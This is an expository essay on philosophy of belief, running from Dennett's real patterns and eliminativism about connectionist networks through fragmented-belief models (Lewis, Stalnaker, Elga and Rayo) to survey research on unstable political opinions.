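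If interpreters tolerate noise, two of them may see different patterns in the same person. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones each predict Ella's behaviour well over the long run but sometimes disagree. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his error as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them had described Ella's real beliefs. He therefore allows for much more indeterminacy than Davidson, who had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two ways of stating the same temperature.

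### What does an inconsistent person believe?

Sydney tells her housemate that there is beer in the fridge, then buys more every evening because there is "none in the house". She is a hard case for both philosophers because, if we can attribute beliefs only by assuming that people are rational, it is unclear which beliefs to attribute to her.

In 1971 Dennett assumed that believers are largely rational. He held that there was little use in crediting something with beliefs unless you also credited it with believing what follows from them. Taken strictly, this makes an ideal believer's beliefs closed under logical consequence. Since a contradiction entails every proposition (explosion), an interpreter who stuck to this ideal could not credit Sydney with two contradictory beliefs without crediting her with every other belief as well.

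Stich objected in 1981 to Dennett's claim that we attribute beliefs to people by assuming they are rational. He described a boy who sells lemonade at twelve cents a glass, takes a quarter, and after some thought hands back eleven cents instead of thirteen. We would naturally say that the boy believes he has given the right change, but a rational agent who knew the price and could subtract wouldn't believe that. Dennett could insist on ideal rationality, but then nobody who makes mistakes counts as a believer. Or he could assume only as much rationality as people actually have, but then an interpreter can't predict much from that assumption without first finding out how people reason.

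Dennett replied the same year by asking which false belief the boy has. The boy might think that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that he has handed over thirteen cents. Either belief would explain the wrong change, but each fits badly with other things the boy would say and do. Dennett saw no need for a fact that decides between them. He thought that the intentional stance fails in such cases, and that to explain the mistake we have to take the design stance and look at how the boy does sums.

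In the terms of *Real Patterns*, the boy's wrong change is noise. That seems right for him, since he may never make the same slip again, but Sydney makes hers every evening. In Dennett's example of people betting on dots, one gambler tolerates the noise while another finds a regularity in it and makes fewer errors. Similarly, an interpreter who thinks Sydney believes there is beer, with occasional lapses, will lose a bet every evening to one who expects her to act as if there is beer when she is at home and as if there is none when she is near the shop. By Dennett's test, the second interpreter has found a real pattern, but it is closer to two agents and a rule for switching between them, rather than one rational agent. Davidson was among those who went on to divide one person's beliefs into compartments.

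### Churchland's case against belief

Churchland agreed with Dennett that we predict each other remarkably well by talking about beliefs, but didn't think this showed that beliefs exist. His position is called eliminative materialism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, the philosopher Cornman introduced the phrase when discussing Richard Rorty's 1965 article about sensations. Churchland applied the idea to beliefs and desires in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981).

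He begins by arguing that common-sense psychology, or "folk psychology", is a theory. One of its laws is that someone who hopes that P and then discovers that P is pleased that P. He argues that such laws relate hopes, discoveries and pleasures by relating propositions, just as the laws of physics relate a body's mass, the force on it and its acceleration by relating numbers. Like any theory, folk psychology could be false, and if it were false enough, scientists would discard it and stop positing beliefs.

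Churchland thinks folk psychology has a poor record. It tells us next to nothing about sleep, mental illness, creativity or how people catch a ball on the run. People once used it to attribute anger to the wind and jealousy to the moon, and have since had to confine it to human beings and the higher animals. Even there, he says, we are hardly better at explaining behaviour with it than Sophocles was.

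Some of this seems unfair. An account of why Sydney went to the fridge needn't also explain sleep, and a theory that people have used for 2,500 years with little change could be stagnant or roughly right. The argument about learning is better. If all learning consisted of storing and manipulating propositional attitudes, no one could explain how infants learn to do that. But this shows only that minds contain something besides beliefs.

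Dennett thought Churchland was relying on a hunch. He had no doubt that neuroscientists would be able to predict some of what we now treat as noise, but he thought few people would want to switch to their descriptions if these were nearly as long as a list of every dot.

### Sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish

In 1981, Churchland lacked a detailed theory of memory without beliefs in it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, thought that neural networks, or "connectionist models", might provide one. They argued that if a certain kind of network is the right account of human memory, then there are no beliefs, but they didn't argue that it is the right account.

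Their argument depends on what they call propositional modularity, which has nothing to do with Fodor's perceptual modules. They say that common sense takes beliefs to be:

- Functionally discrete. You can gain or lose one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else.
- Semantically interpretable. Each has a content, and we generalise about people by content, as when we say that people who see a dog nearby usually come to believe that there is a dog nearby.
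- Causally active. A belief can contribute to one inference or action and play no part in another.

They illustrate the last of these with Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about which beliefs he relied on.

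#### How the network works

Ramsey and colleagues built Network A to judge whether sentences are true. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which makes 68 connections if each unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Each sentence goes in as sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111.

Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by the weight of the connection that carries it, adds up the results and a number of its own called a bias, and converts the total into a level of activation. The output unit does the same with the activations of the four hidden units. An output near 1 counts as "true" and one near 0 as "false".

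The training set had ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". The researchers used backpropagation, a procedure that repeatedly compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error. They stopped training when every true sentence produced an output above 0.9 and every false one an output below 0.1. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

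Network A stores the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stores only that information. Many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to each answer, and each also contributes to the answers for other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular sentence played a role in a given computation.

They then trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In an older kind of model, one could point to the item that had been added. Network B's weights differed from the first network's in many places, and the differences didn't correspond to the extra sentence. The comparison shows less than it seems to, because two networks trained on identical sentences will usually also differ if they start from different random weights. But that variation supports another of their points, that endlessly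 many networks could store the information that dogs have fur while having nothing else in common that a connectionist would recognise. In common-sense psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur form a natural group, but these networks would form what Ramsey and colleagues call a "chaotically disjunctive set".

The pattern of activation that a sentence produces is a poor candidate for a belief, because it exists only while the network is processing the sentence. "Dogs have fur" gives the four hidden units of Network A the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which is easy to tell from the other patterns, but the network can have only one pattern at a time. You have presumably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with thousands of other things. A disposition to produce the pattern would last longer, but Ramsey and colleagues object that the same weights underlie all these dispositions,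 so none of them can be active while the rest are idle.

#### From the network to no beliefs

The whole argument is roughly this:

1. Common sense is committed to propositional modularity.
2. Networks like A and B contain no states that are discrete, interpretable and causally active in the way it requires.
3. So if human memory works like these networks, common sense is badly wrong about what beliefs are.
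4. If common sense is that badly wrong, there are no beliefs.
5. So if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs.

Step 4 is necessary because people can be very wrong about things that exist. Ptolemy was wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that his planets were unreal. Chemists did, however, conclude that phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they have no general rule for telling these cases apart, and that the decision depends on a judgement about how different the entities in the old and new theories are.

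Critics had doubted that such networks could store hundreds of thousands of propositions, or learn a new one without massive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues left this open, since their conclusion is conditional. They expected someone like Fodor to accept the conditional and argue in reverse that, because there obviously are beliefs, human memory can't work like this.

### Can a distributed belief act on its own?

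In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) attack step 2. They think it assumes that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, everything else those units and connections encode is active too. They offer a network as a counterexample. Ramsey objected that the features of their network that act separately are not the ones that are truly distributed.

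In Network A's input codes, none of the original sixteen sentences switches on the ninth or tenth input unit, but "Fish have eggs" switches on both. So you could teach Network A that fish have eggs by changing only the eight connections from those two units, until the hidden units respond to the sentence exactly as they do to "Fish have gills". The answers to the original sixteen sentences couldn't change, because the two units are off for all of them. You could also remove the new information without changing those answers.

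So even this network could gain and lose a single belief. But Ramsey's objection applies here too. The code for "eggs" uses two inputs that nothing else in the training set needs, so the eight connections from those inputs store the belief locally. To refute step 2 in general, someone would have to find discrete contributions in a network that has no connections used by only one belief. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they couldn't rule out a hidden discrete code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. Researchers have since looked for something of the kind in language models.

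Andy Clark replies in *Beyond Eliminativism* that a good higher-level explanation can group together mechanisms that are physically very different, and that talk of beliefs may do this even if it picks out no discrete states of processing. This is a good answer to the complaint about the chaotic set. Dennett makes a similar point with a "Free Lunch" sign, which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The people in the crowd share a belief about lunch, and we can predict the crowd without knowing anything about their neurons.

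It doesn't settle whether one belief can cause an action while another plays no part in it. Clark proposes a test for this, which Stich describes and criticises in *Do True Believers Exist?*. On this test, a belief caused an action if you wouldn't have performed the action without the belief. Clark would have dialled 999 after seeing a car crash even if he had never believed that cats have fur, so that belief wasn't a cause.

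Stich objects that the test gives the wrong answer about Clouseau. Suppose he relied on his belief about the train. Without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so by Clark's test the belief about the train wasn't a cause. This is a problem with the test more than with distributed memory, because it would also arise if Clouseau's beliefs were sentences on index cards. Clark still needs another way to identify which belief Clouseau relied on.

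In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) finds a gap in step 2. Ramsey and colleagues show that no separate part of the network represents a given proposition, and infer that the representation has no effects of its own, but Egan points out that they never argue for this inference. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as a distinct cause, although she thinks biochemists are unlikely to find a distinct unit corresponding to it. The example is unfortunate, because biochemists had known for decades that the disease comes from a single changed amino acid in haemoglobin.

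Sound illustrates Egan's point better. When a singer and a pianist perform together, a single pressure wave reaches a wine glass on the table. No part of the wave belongs to the singer alone, but it can still be true that the singer's high note, and not the piano, cracked the glass. So Egan is right that the inference fails. But we can make sense of the claim about the singer because we know how to separate a wave into its components, and nobody in this debate had a comparable method for separating the beliefs in a large distributed network.

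### Does common sense care how beliefs are stored?

Step 1 can also be challenged. Egan accepts that common sense treats beliefs as inner causes with contents, but denies that it includes any view about what they are made of. Children can explain people's behaviour by citing beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, but show no sign of having opinions about cognitive architecture. Adults agree to a striking extent about what other people believe while knowing very little about what beliefs are. On her account, only something fantastical would show that we have no beliefs, such as the discovery that Martians operate most of us by remote control.

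Curry (2018) argues in *Beliefs as inner causes* that there is no good evidence that ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes. He thinks recent experiments fit Ryle's view at least as well.

Egan's evidence makes it doubtful that common sense requires separate storage. The Clouseau example still has some force, because people with no theory of memory can ask whether his belief about the train or his belief about the hotel led him to conclude that the butler was lying. If human memory is a network in which that question has no answer, they are wrong to expect one, but it is much less clear that they would also be wrong to say that Clouseau believed the hotel was closed.

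Stich came to doubt step 4. In *Do True Believers Exist?* he points out that if a few false claims about beliefs showed that there are none, hardly anything would exist, since nearly every theory contains some mistakes. William Lycan had taken the opposite extreme, saying that "belief" refers to some inner state that psychologists will one day describe, however wrong we are about it now. Ramsey and colleagues had replied in 1990 that by this standard phlogiston also exists and is simply oxygen. They thought the truth lay between the two extremes. Stich now thought that there was no correct theory of reference for such cases, and that "there are no beliefs" was probably neither true nor false.

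That leaves the weaker claim that beliefs will play no part in a mature science of the causes of behaviour. In *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?*, Stich separates this from the claim that beliefs don't exist. If human memory did turn out to work like Network A, psychologists might well stop mentioning beliefs when explaining how Sydney remembers where the beer is, but her housemate could still mention them when predicting that she was about to get up from the sofa.

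## Dividing one person's beliefs into compartments, 1981 to 2021

Sydney acts as if there is beer in the fridge when she is at home, and as if there is none when she is near the shop. An interpreter who must treat her beliefs as consistent can't say much about this. In the early 1980s several philosophers suggested crediting such a person with more than one body of belief, each consistent on its own. Christopher Cherniak argued that we should expect such minds because nobody has time to compare all their beliefs with one another.

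### Minimal rationality

In papers of 1981 and 1983, Cherniak objected to theories on which a rational person is a perfect logician. His *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988) argues that even a fast computer could not feasibly check a hundred beliefs by going through every combination of true and false. Cherniak imagines a machine that checks each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. It could not finish checking 138 logically independent beliefs even in 20 billion years, his generous figure for the age of the universe.

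A person might check only whether pairs of beliefs conflict. Cherniak guesses that an adult's general knowledge contains 100,000 items, which make 5 billion pairs. Checking one pair a second would take 158 years. A brain could perhaps check many pairs at once, but it would still miss any three beliefs that conflict only when taken together. There are about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ groups of three, and checking one a second would take 5 million years.

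So Cherniak proposed a weaker standard, which he called minimal rationality. According to *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (Hoek, 2024), minimally rational people see the direct consequences of their beliefs but can miss remote ones. They avoid blatant contradictions but may have hidden ones. They make easy inferences when they need to, and the more effort an inference takes, the less likely they are to make it. In one of Hoek's examples, Joe knows he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is this Wednesday, but he hasn't put the two together. He looks in his diary, finds nothing for Wednesday evening, and concludes he is free. His beliefs are now inconsistent, though he has done nothing very foolish.

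It is hard to say exactly what a "direct" consequence is. If people believed all the direct consequences of their beliefs, they would also believe the direct consequences of those, and a long enough series of easy steps can lead to a very hard theorem.

Cherniak (1983) applies the same reasoning to memory. A creature that has to act soon can't search everything it knows, so it needs a small short-term store that it can search quickly, and a rough way of deciding what to put there. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, find this convincing and add that such shortcuts work differently in different circumstances, so different information is available in each. This is a good argument that people use only part of what they believe at any one time. It doesn't show that the parts have fixed boundaries, since a mind could equally well select slightly different beliefs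 from one large store each time.

### Belief as a set of possible worlds

Philosophers who wanted to describe divided minds precisely mostly began with a model that has no divisions at all. A possible world, in this model, is a complete way things could be. A person's belief state is the set of worlds that they haven't ruled out. If B is that set, then:

> The person believes that p if and only if p is true in every world in B.

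Suppose there were only two things to find out, whether Sydney's fridge is in the kitchen or the garage and whether there is beer in it. That makes four worlds. If Sydney knows that the fridge is in the kitchen but hasn't looked inside, B contains two of them. When she opens the door and sees beer, she rules out one. In the remaining world there is beer in the kitchen, so she believes that too, without inferring it.

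Belief is therefore closed under logical consequence in this model. Suppose Sydney believes p and believes q, and r follows from the two together. Then p and q are both true in every world in B, so r is true in all those worlds too. She therefore believes r, however long the shortest proof of r is.

Her beliefs must also be consistent. p and "not p" are never both true in the same world, so she can be represented as believing both only if B is empty. But then every claim is true "in every world in B", because B contains no world where it is false, so Sydney believes every claim, including that the moon is hollow.

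Robert Stalnaker defended the model in *Inquiry* (1984) with an account of what beliefs are. As Bjerring and Tang (2023) explain in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, Stalnaker holds that to believe that p is to be in a state that, under optimal conditions, you would be in only if p were true. A fuel gauge works in much the same way. When a good gauge points to half, its one needle indicates that the tank is half full, and therefore also that it is not empty and not a quarter full. If beliefs are like that, we should expect closure. This account also solves the problem of tacit belief, because a state that rules out every world with more than four bottles in Cynthia's fridge rules out every world with more than 100.

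The model leaves no room for minimal rationality. Hoek points out that if p entails q, then "p" and "p and q" are true in exactly the same worlds, so in this model they are the same belief. So either people don't make even the inference from "p and q" to "q", which is about as easy as an inference can be, or they believe everything that follows from anything they believe. Stalnaker's own example is King William, who believed that he could avoid war with France. It follows that he could avoid nuclear war with France, but he surely had no beliefs about nuclear war.

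### Nassau Street and the railroad

David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), used his own mistake to show how one could keep the model and still allow for inconsistency. He lived in Princeton, and used to think:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
- The railroad nearby runs roughly north–south.
- The street and the railroad are roughly parallel.

Lewis took "roughly" to mean within 20 degrees. Even if the street was 20 degrees off east–west and the railroad 20 degrees off north–south, each turned toward the other, they would still be 50 degrees apart. So there is no world where all three claims are true. If a single set of worlds represented Lewis's beliefs, it would be empty, and he would believe everything.

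He didn't. He says his beliefs were in overlapping fragments, which came into action in different situations and never all at once. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another the belief about the railroad, and both the belief that the two were parallel. He therefore had two sets of possible worlds instead of one, and neither was empty.

Lewis counts a claim among the person's beliefs if at least one fragment contains it. Each fragment also contains everything that follows from its contents. In the street fragment, for instance, the railroad must be within 40 degrees of east–west, since it is roughly parallel to a street that runs roughly east–west. So that fragment contains the claim that the railroad does not run roughly north–south.

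| Claim | Street fragment | Railroad fragment | Did Lewis believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The street runs east–west | Yes | No | Yes |
| The railroad runs north–south | No | Yes | Yes |
| The two are parallel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The railroad does not run north–south | Yes | No | Yes |
| The railroad both does and does not run north–south | No | No | No |

Lewis thus believed a claim and also believed its negation, but he never believed their conjunction, because no single fragment contained both. Explosion fails for the same reason, since its last step needs one premise from each fragment.

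Lewis was arguing against logicians who wanted to limit the effects of contradictions by weakening logic. Some of them, including Priest, thought that a sentence could be both true and false. Lewis thought this was impossible and admitted that he couldn't defend his opinion without assuming what they denied. But he argued that people with inconsistent beliefs don't need a weaker logic. He was inclined to think that every classical inference is safe within a fragment, but that combining premises from different fragments is unsafe, even in the simple inference from "p" and "q" separately to "p and q".

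Once he noticed the conflict, he concluded that the street and the railroad both run roughly from northeast to southwest. He gave up both beliefs about compass directions and kept the one the fragments had shared.

One could instead keep a single body of belief and let it be inconsistent, for example by allowing impossible worlds into the set. Andy Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021) argues that this wouldn't help. (This is not the Egan who compared beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia.) Egan adds to the story that Lewis, if asked for north, points across the street when walking on Nassau Street and along the tracks when sitting on the train. Someone who thought that Princeton was geometrically impossible might give up, or read about strange geometries. Lewis behaves sensibly in both places, but as if he had a different map in each. This seems right, and it means that unity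 is the assumption to drop, since dropping consistency alone would leave his behaviour unexplained.

### Theorems that nobody has noticed

Stalnaker used fragments to address a different problem, called logical omniscience. In the possible-worlds model, every truth of logic and mathematics is true in every world, so the model implies that everyone believes all of them.

Stalnaker first replies that there is only one necessary proposition, and everyone believes it. On his view, people may still not know that a certain string of symbols expresses it, which is an ordinary contingent fact. But he saw that this wasn't enough. Suppose a student knows that each axiom of some logical system expresses a truth, and that the system's rule of inference always leads from truths to truths. It follows that every theorem expresses a truth. If her beliefs about symbols are closed, she knows this about every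 theorem too, so her ignorance of any theorem would still be unexplained.

So he divided the student's beliefs. He suggested that a person can be in two stable belief states at the same time, each of which explains what she does in some situations or for some kinds of action. If one of these states, or fragments, contains "it is raining" and another contains "if it rains, the match is off", she may set out for the match with an umbrella. Similarly, she may know all the axioms but have them scattered over several fragments, none of which contains everything she needs to prove the theorem.

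Bjerring and Tang object that this leaves the problem in place within each fragment, which is still a set of possible worlds and so still closed under entailment. If a student has the axioms and the rule in one fragment, then in that fragment she knows every theorem that follows from them, however long the proof. Bjerring and Tang call this local omniscience. A student with both on an index card in front of her can usually take the first step of a proof immediately, which suggests that she has them in the same fragment, yet she may have no idea whether the theorem on the next page is true. This counts against a defender who replies that the axioms and the rule are never in the same fragment. Fragments explain well why people fail to put two things together, but not why it is hard to work out what follows from things they are already thinking about.

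### Which information, and when

Egan borrows an image from Seth Yalcin for the fragmented picture. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had called belief a map by which we steer, and Yalcin suggests that we have an atlas and steer by different pages. To describe a person fully, you have to list the pages and say when the person uses each one, because someone else might have Lewis's two maps but use the railroad map on Nassau Street and the street map on the train.

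In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo divide a person's beliefs using what they call access tables. Each row lists a situation in which the person might have to act and the information available to them in it. Elga and Rayo introduce the idea with telephone directories. In the early 1980s, hackers prized directories that listed numbers in numerical order, with the name next to each. An ordinary directory contained the same information, but you would have to read hundreds of pages of it to find out whose number you had.

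Their best-known case is a word puzzle. Is there an English word that ends in "mt"? Many people are stuck for a while, although they have known for years that "dreamt" is a word and how to spell it. A table for someone who is stuck might look like this:

| Situation | Relevant information available |
|---|---|
| Writing "dreamt" in an essay | "Dreamt" is an English word, spelled d-r-e-a-m-t |
| Answering "Is 'dreamt' an English word that ends in 'mt'?" | The same |
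| Filling in a crossword entry with four blanks and then "mt" | None |

When the answer comes to the solver, the last row changes. Elga and Rayo doubt that she has learned anything new at that moment. She can now use old information for a new purpose.

Elga and Rayo show that we leave something out if we say only that the solver half-believes it, or that a divided person believes both sides of a contradiction. Their example is a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. Another witness might pick out beardless men and describe a bearded one. Both believe that the culprit had a beard and also believe that he didn't, so we can't use that description to predict which of them will do what. Calling them unsure would also be wrong, because neither hesitates.

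The rows have to specify tasks as well as places and times. Egan adapts Stalnaker's case of a chess player, here called Ron, who plays shrewdly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. He does both at once, so we couldn't tell from his circumstances alone which beliefs he is using.

#### Watson and the bomb

Elga and Rayo also want to say what it is rational for such people to do. In their example, Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem in the next few seconds. Moriarty has left the answer on a note nearby. It is obviously rational for Watson to look at the note. But in standard decision theory, a rational agent has a credence of 1 in every logical truth, so Watson would already be certain of the answer and looking would waste effort.

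Suppose the explosion has a value of −1,000,000, reading the note has a value of −1, and the answer is either "yes" or "no". If Watson is certain of the right answer, giving it straight away is worth 0, which is better than −1. If his credence in each answer is 0.5, guessing is worth 0.5 × −1,000,000 = −500,000, and he should read the note. Under Elga and Rayo's rule, a person should choose the option with the highest expected value according to the credences in the row for their present situation. Watson's row can leave him unsure of the answer if, as Stalnaker would have it, his uncertainty is about which sentence expresses a truth.

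It would be easier to give Watson one set of credences and drop the requirement that they be logically perfect. Elga and Rayo have a neat argument against this. Even an ordinary rational person should respect obvious entailments. For instance, their credence that it is sunny and windy shouldn't be higher than their credence that it is sunny. Now take a long proof from A₁ to Aₙ in which every step is obvious. If q is the person's credence function and it respects each step, then

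> q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

and so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). A person with a single credence function who respects all the obvious steps therefore respects the whole proof, even if it would take an expert hours to find. This is the difficulty about direct consequences again, in terms of probability. With several credence functions, the person can pass from one to the next as their attention moves along the proof, and each brings the next batch of obvious consequences within reach. Rationality then requires Watson to be able to follow easy steps, without requiring him to have taken them all already. Bjerring and Tang think the problem of local omniscience affects this theory too, because each row still contains a logically perfect set of credences.

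### Beliefs as answers to questions

Access tables don't specify what their rows should be. In *Belief As Question-Sensitive*, Yalcin (2018) is more definite, proposing that people have beliefs relative to questions.

In this theory, a question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. "Will there be war with France?" makes two groups, the worlds with a war and the worlds without one. Relative to that question, a person's available beliefs are those that pick out whole groups. King William ruled out the worlds with a war, so he believed that there would be no war. "There will be no nuclear war" is true in all the worlds he had left, but it is also true in some of the worlds with a war, such as those where the armies use muskets, so it doesn't pick out whole groups. It isn't even a partial answer to any question William was asking, so he didn't have that belief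 available.

The crossword example is similar. The question "Is 'dreamt' an English word that ends in 'mt'?" divides possible worlds into two groups, while "Which English words end in 'mt'?" divides them much more finely, with a separate group for each list of words that might be the answer. Someone can have an answer to the first question without having one to the second.

This improves on listing situations because it explains why some consequences of a belief are available and others aren't. Hoek develops it into a theory of minimal rationality, in which beliefs are answers to questions and connections between their subjects link them indirectly into a "web of questions", so that they are neither sealed off from one another nor perfectly integrated. But the approach seems to fit King William's case better than Lewis's. "Which way does the railroad run?" is the same question on the train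 as on Nassau Street, and Lewis answered it differently in each place, so a description of his beliefs would still have to mention where he was.

### When it helps to be divided

Egan argued in 2008 that fragmentation can be useful, though so far it has looked like a defect that a person with more time or a better memory would not have. Human perception produces beliefs immediately and is sometimes wrong. If every new belief immediately affected everything else a person thinks, a single false one could do a lot of damage. A divided mind can isolate a false belief so that it supports fewer inferences and guides fewer actions.

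In the 2021 chapter, Egan also imagines a student who becomes convinced in a philosophy seminar that nothing ever causes anything else. She may be better off using that belief only in the seminar and relying on her old beliefs when she plays billiards afterwards.

But divisions help only if they fall in the right places. Ignoring your beliefs about the streets of Baltimore does no harm while you are driving around New Brunswick. A friend of Egan's, however, lost power during a thunderstorm and, when the television went dark, went upstairs to check email on the computer instead. The friend knew that computers need electricity and that the whole house had lost it, but failed to use this knowledge when it mattered. So an argument that quarantine can be useful doesn't show that people's actual divisions are mostly useful.

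### Do fragments explain anything?

In *Against fragmentation* (2014), Norby argues that fragments don't correspond to anything psychologically real and that talk of them merely redescribes what we wanted to explain. He considers a man called Magellan, who has Lewis's three beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street.

Norby first asks what in the mind a fragment could be. Psychologists divide memory into systems, but beliefs in the same system can come to mind separately. Whether you remember something depends on how recently you last remembered it, how often you have rehearsed it, and what cues are present. You may be unable to name the capital of Oregon until someone gives you its first letters, "Sal". Or suppose you believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids, and that anything with eight legs is an arachnid. There is good evidence that a single memory system handles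 what people know about animals. Yet a picture of an octopus might remind you of the first two beliefs and not the third. Beliefs in the same memory system would then belong to different fragments.

Perhaps fragments are just a useful way to model people, whatever goes on inside them. Norby thinks that the model then makes no real predictions:

1. The model's law is that if you believe that p, you are disposed to act as if p is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active.
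2. For a fragment to be active is just for you to be disposed to act as if its contents are true.
3. So the law amounts to this: when you are disposed to act as if p is true, you are disposed to act as if p is true.

Psychologists could discover which cues make Magellan use which belief, and this would give the law some content. But Norby says the facts about cues would then provide the whole explanation, without any need for fragments.

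Acting as if p is true in some circumstances is also not enough for believing p. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may talk as if his tooth is gold to keep the conversation going, even though I know it isn't.

Elga and Rayo reply to some of these objections by making no claim about how the brain works. An access table describes what information a person can use and when, just as ordinary decision theory describes degrees of belief without saying how the brain produces them. They borrow a comparison from Rohit Parikh. If you order a book and it arrives quickly, you may not care whether the seller had it in a warehouse or printed it when you ordered. The same table could describe both a human and an alien whose brain works quite differently, so it is no objection that the rows don't match systems in memory.

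They agree that a table with a separate row for every tiny difference in circumstances would be trivial, because it would only list what the person does. They therefore want rows fine enough to capture most of the person's rational behaviour but coarse enough to form a reasonably systematic description. Choosing such rows takes much the same judgement as applying Dennett's test for a real pattern, which requires the description to be shorter than the data.

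This is a better answer to the charge of triviality than it may look. Norby's law is empty when applied to one belief at a time, but a fragment groups several beliefs together. If Lewis is on Nassau Street and points across it for north, the model predicts that he will look along the street for the sunset and draw the railroad running east–west on a map. If he instead has a separate, unrelated opinion about each of these things, the model with two fragments is wrong. Norby's evidence about cues suggests that real beliefs may not stay in such tidy groups, because one cue can bring two beliefs to mind together and another can bring up only one of them. Experiments are needed to find out how often they do stay together.

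Norby's gold tooth example is harder to deal with, because it is a problem for Lewis and Stalnaker's rule that a person believes whatever at least one of their fragments contains. Elga and Rayo reject the rule. They prefer Schwitzgebel's idea that each belief goes with a cluster of dispositions, and say that someone has the belief if their table predicts enough of the cluster. A person who goes along with a remark about a gold tooth for one conversation has very few of these dispositions. But the same test may make Lewis an in-between case, since he had perhaps half of the dispositions of a person who thinks that the railroad runs north–south. If so, there may be no pair of contradictory beliefs for the fragments to keep apart.

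*Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, a chapter in the same collection as Egan's, describes the choice as a dilemma in which fragments risk being either "explanatorily lightweight" or empirically refuted. Elga and Rayo avoid refutation by claiming less, while Bendaña and Mandelbaum risk it by treating fragments as a hypothesis about how memory is built.

The difference is considerable for Sydney. An access table can record that "there is beer" is available to her in the kitchen and "there is none" is available to her near the shop. The table would be the same whether she had stored both claims years ago or had stored neither and made up her mind each time the subject of beer came up.

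## Answers that change with the question: are opinions stored at all? 1964 to now

If Sydney makes up her mind about the beer each time the subject comes up, she may have stored neither "there is beer in the fridge" nor its opposite. She must have stored something, perhaps a memory of putting bottles in the fridge on Monday and another of her brother leaving with a heavy bag. She thinks of the bottles when she is in the kitchen and of the bag when she is near the shop. Some psychologists think people construct attitudes in general this way, temporarily and from whatever comes to mind.

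There are at least three explanations of why someone's answers change. The person may have one stored opinion and report it unreliably, have two stored opinions that conflict, or have no stored opinion and construct one from a mixed collection of material. Much of the evidence comes from politics, because survey researchers have often asked the same people the same questions more than once.

### Thirteen out of twenty

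The American political scientist Philip Converse started this debate in 1964. He used a panel survey, in which interviewers questioned the same voters several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical policy question, about thirteen in twenty people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. From votes in Congress, Converse estimated that eighteen in twenty congressmen would have kept the same position.

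People's answers changed most on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electrical power. Their first and second answers predicted their third equally well, whereas the second should have predicted it better if voters had been gradually changing their minds. Converse explained this by dividing voters into a small group with firm opinions and a large group who answered at random, and this model fitted the answers from the three interviews almost perfectly. He concluded that much of the electorate had no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians had fought over for years.

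He also found that voters' opinions on different issues were only weakly related. He compared voters with candidates for Congress in 1958, using a measure on which 0 means that one opinion is no help in predicting another and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. For pairs of domestic issues, the average was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the voters. For views on federal housing and government help with employment, it was 0.59 among the candidates and 0.08 among the voters.

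Weak links of this kind don't show that anyone's beliefs are inconsistent. You can want the government to guarantee jobs and stay out of housing without contradicting yourself. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) explain in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* that Converse thought politicians bundle issues together for mundane reasons, such as keeping the support of key groups, and only later come to see the bundles as natural. A voter with an unusual combination of views may just not have learned which positions are bundled together. Converse considered whether voters might have well-organised views of their own, but replied that such views should at least stay the same from one interview to the next.

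Converse did discuss one clearer case of inconsistency. Americans widely endorsed general principles of freedom and tolerance, but many rejected the most direct applications of those principles. He thought these people honestly held both opinions and didn't realise that the two belonged together. Their store of beliefs would then be divided, which is different from having no opinion.

### Three explanations of one number

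In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), Zaller and Feldman offered another explanation of unstable answers. They think most people have reasons on both sides of most issues. When an interviewer asks a question, a few of these "considerations" come to mind, especially ones the person has thought about recently, and the person averages them to answer. Someone who rarely thinks about the issue may rely on just one. In May 1987, a teacher told interviewers that the government should spend more because education was in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and said nothing about education.

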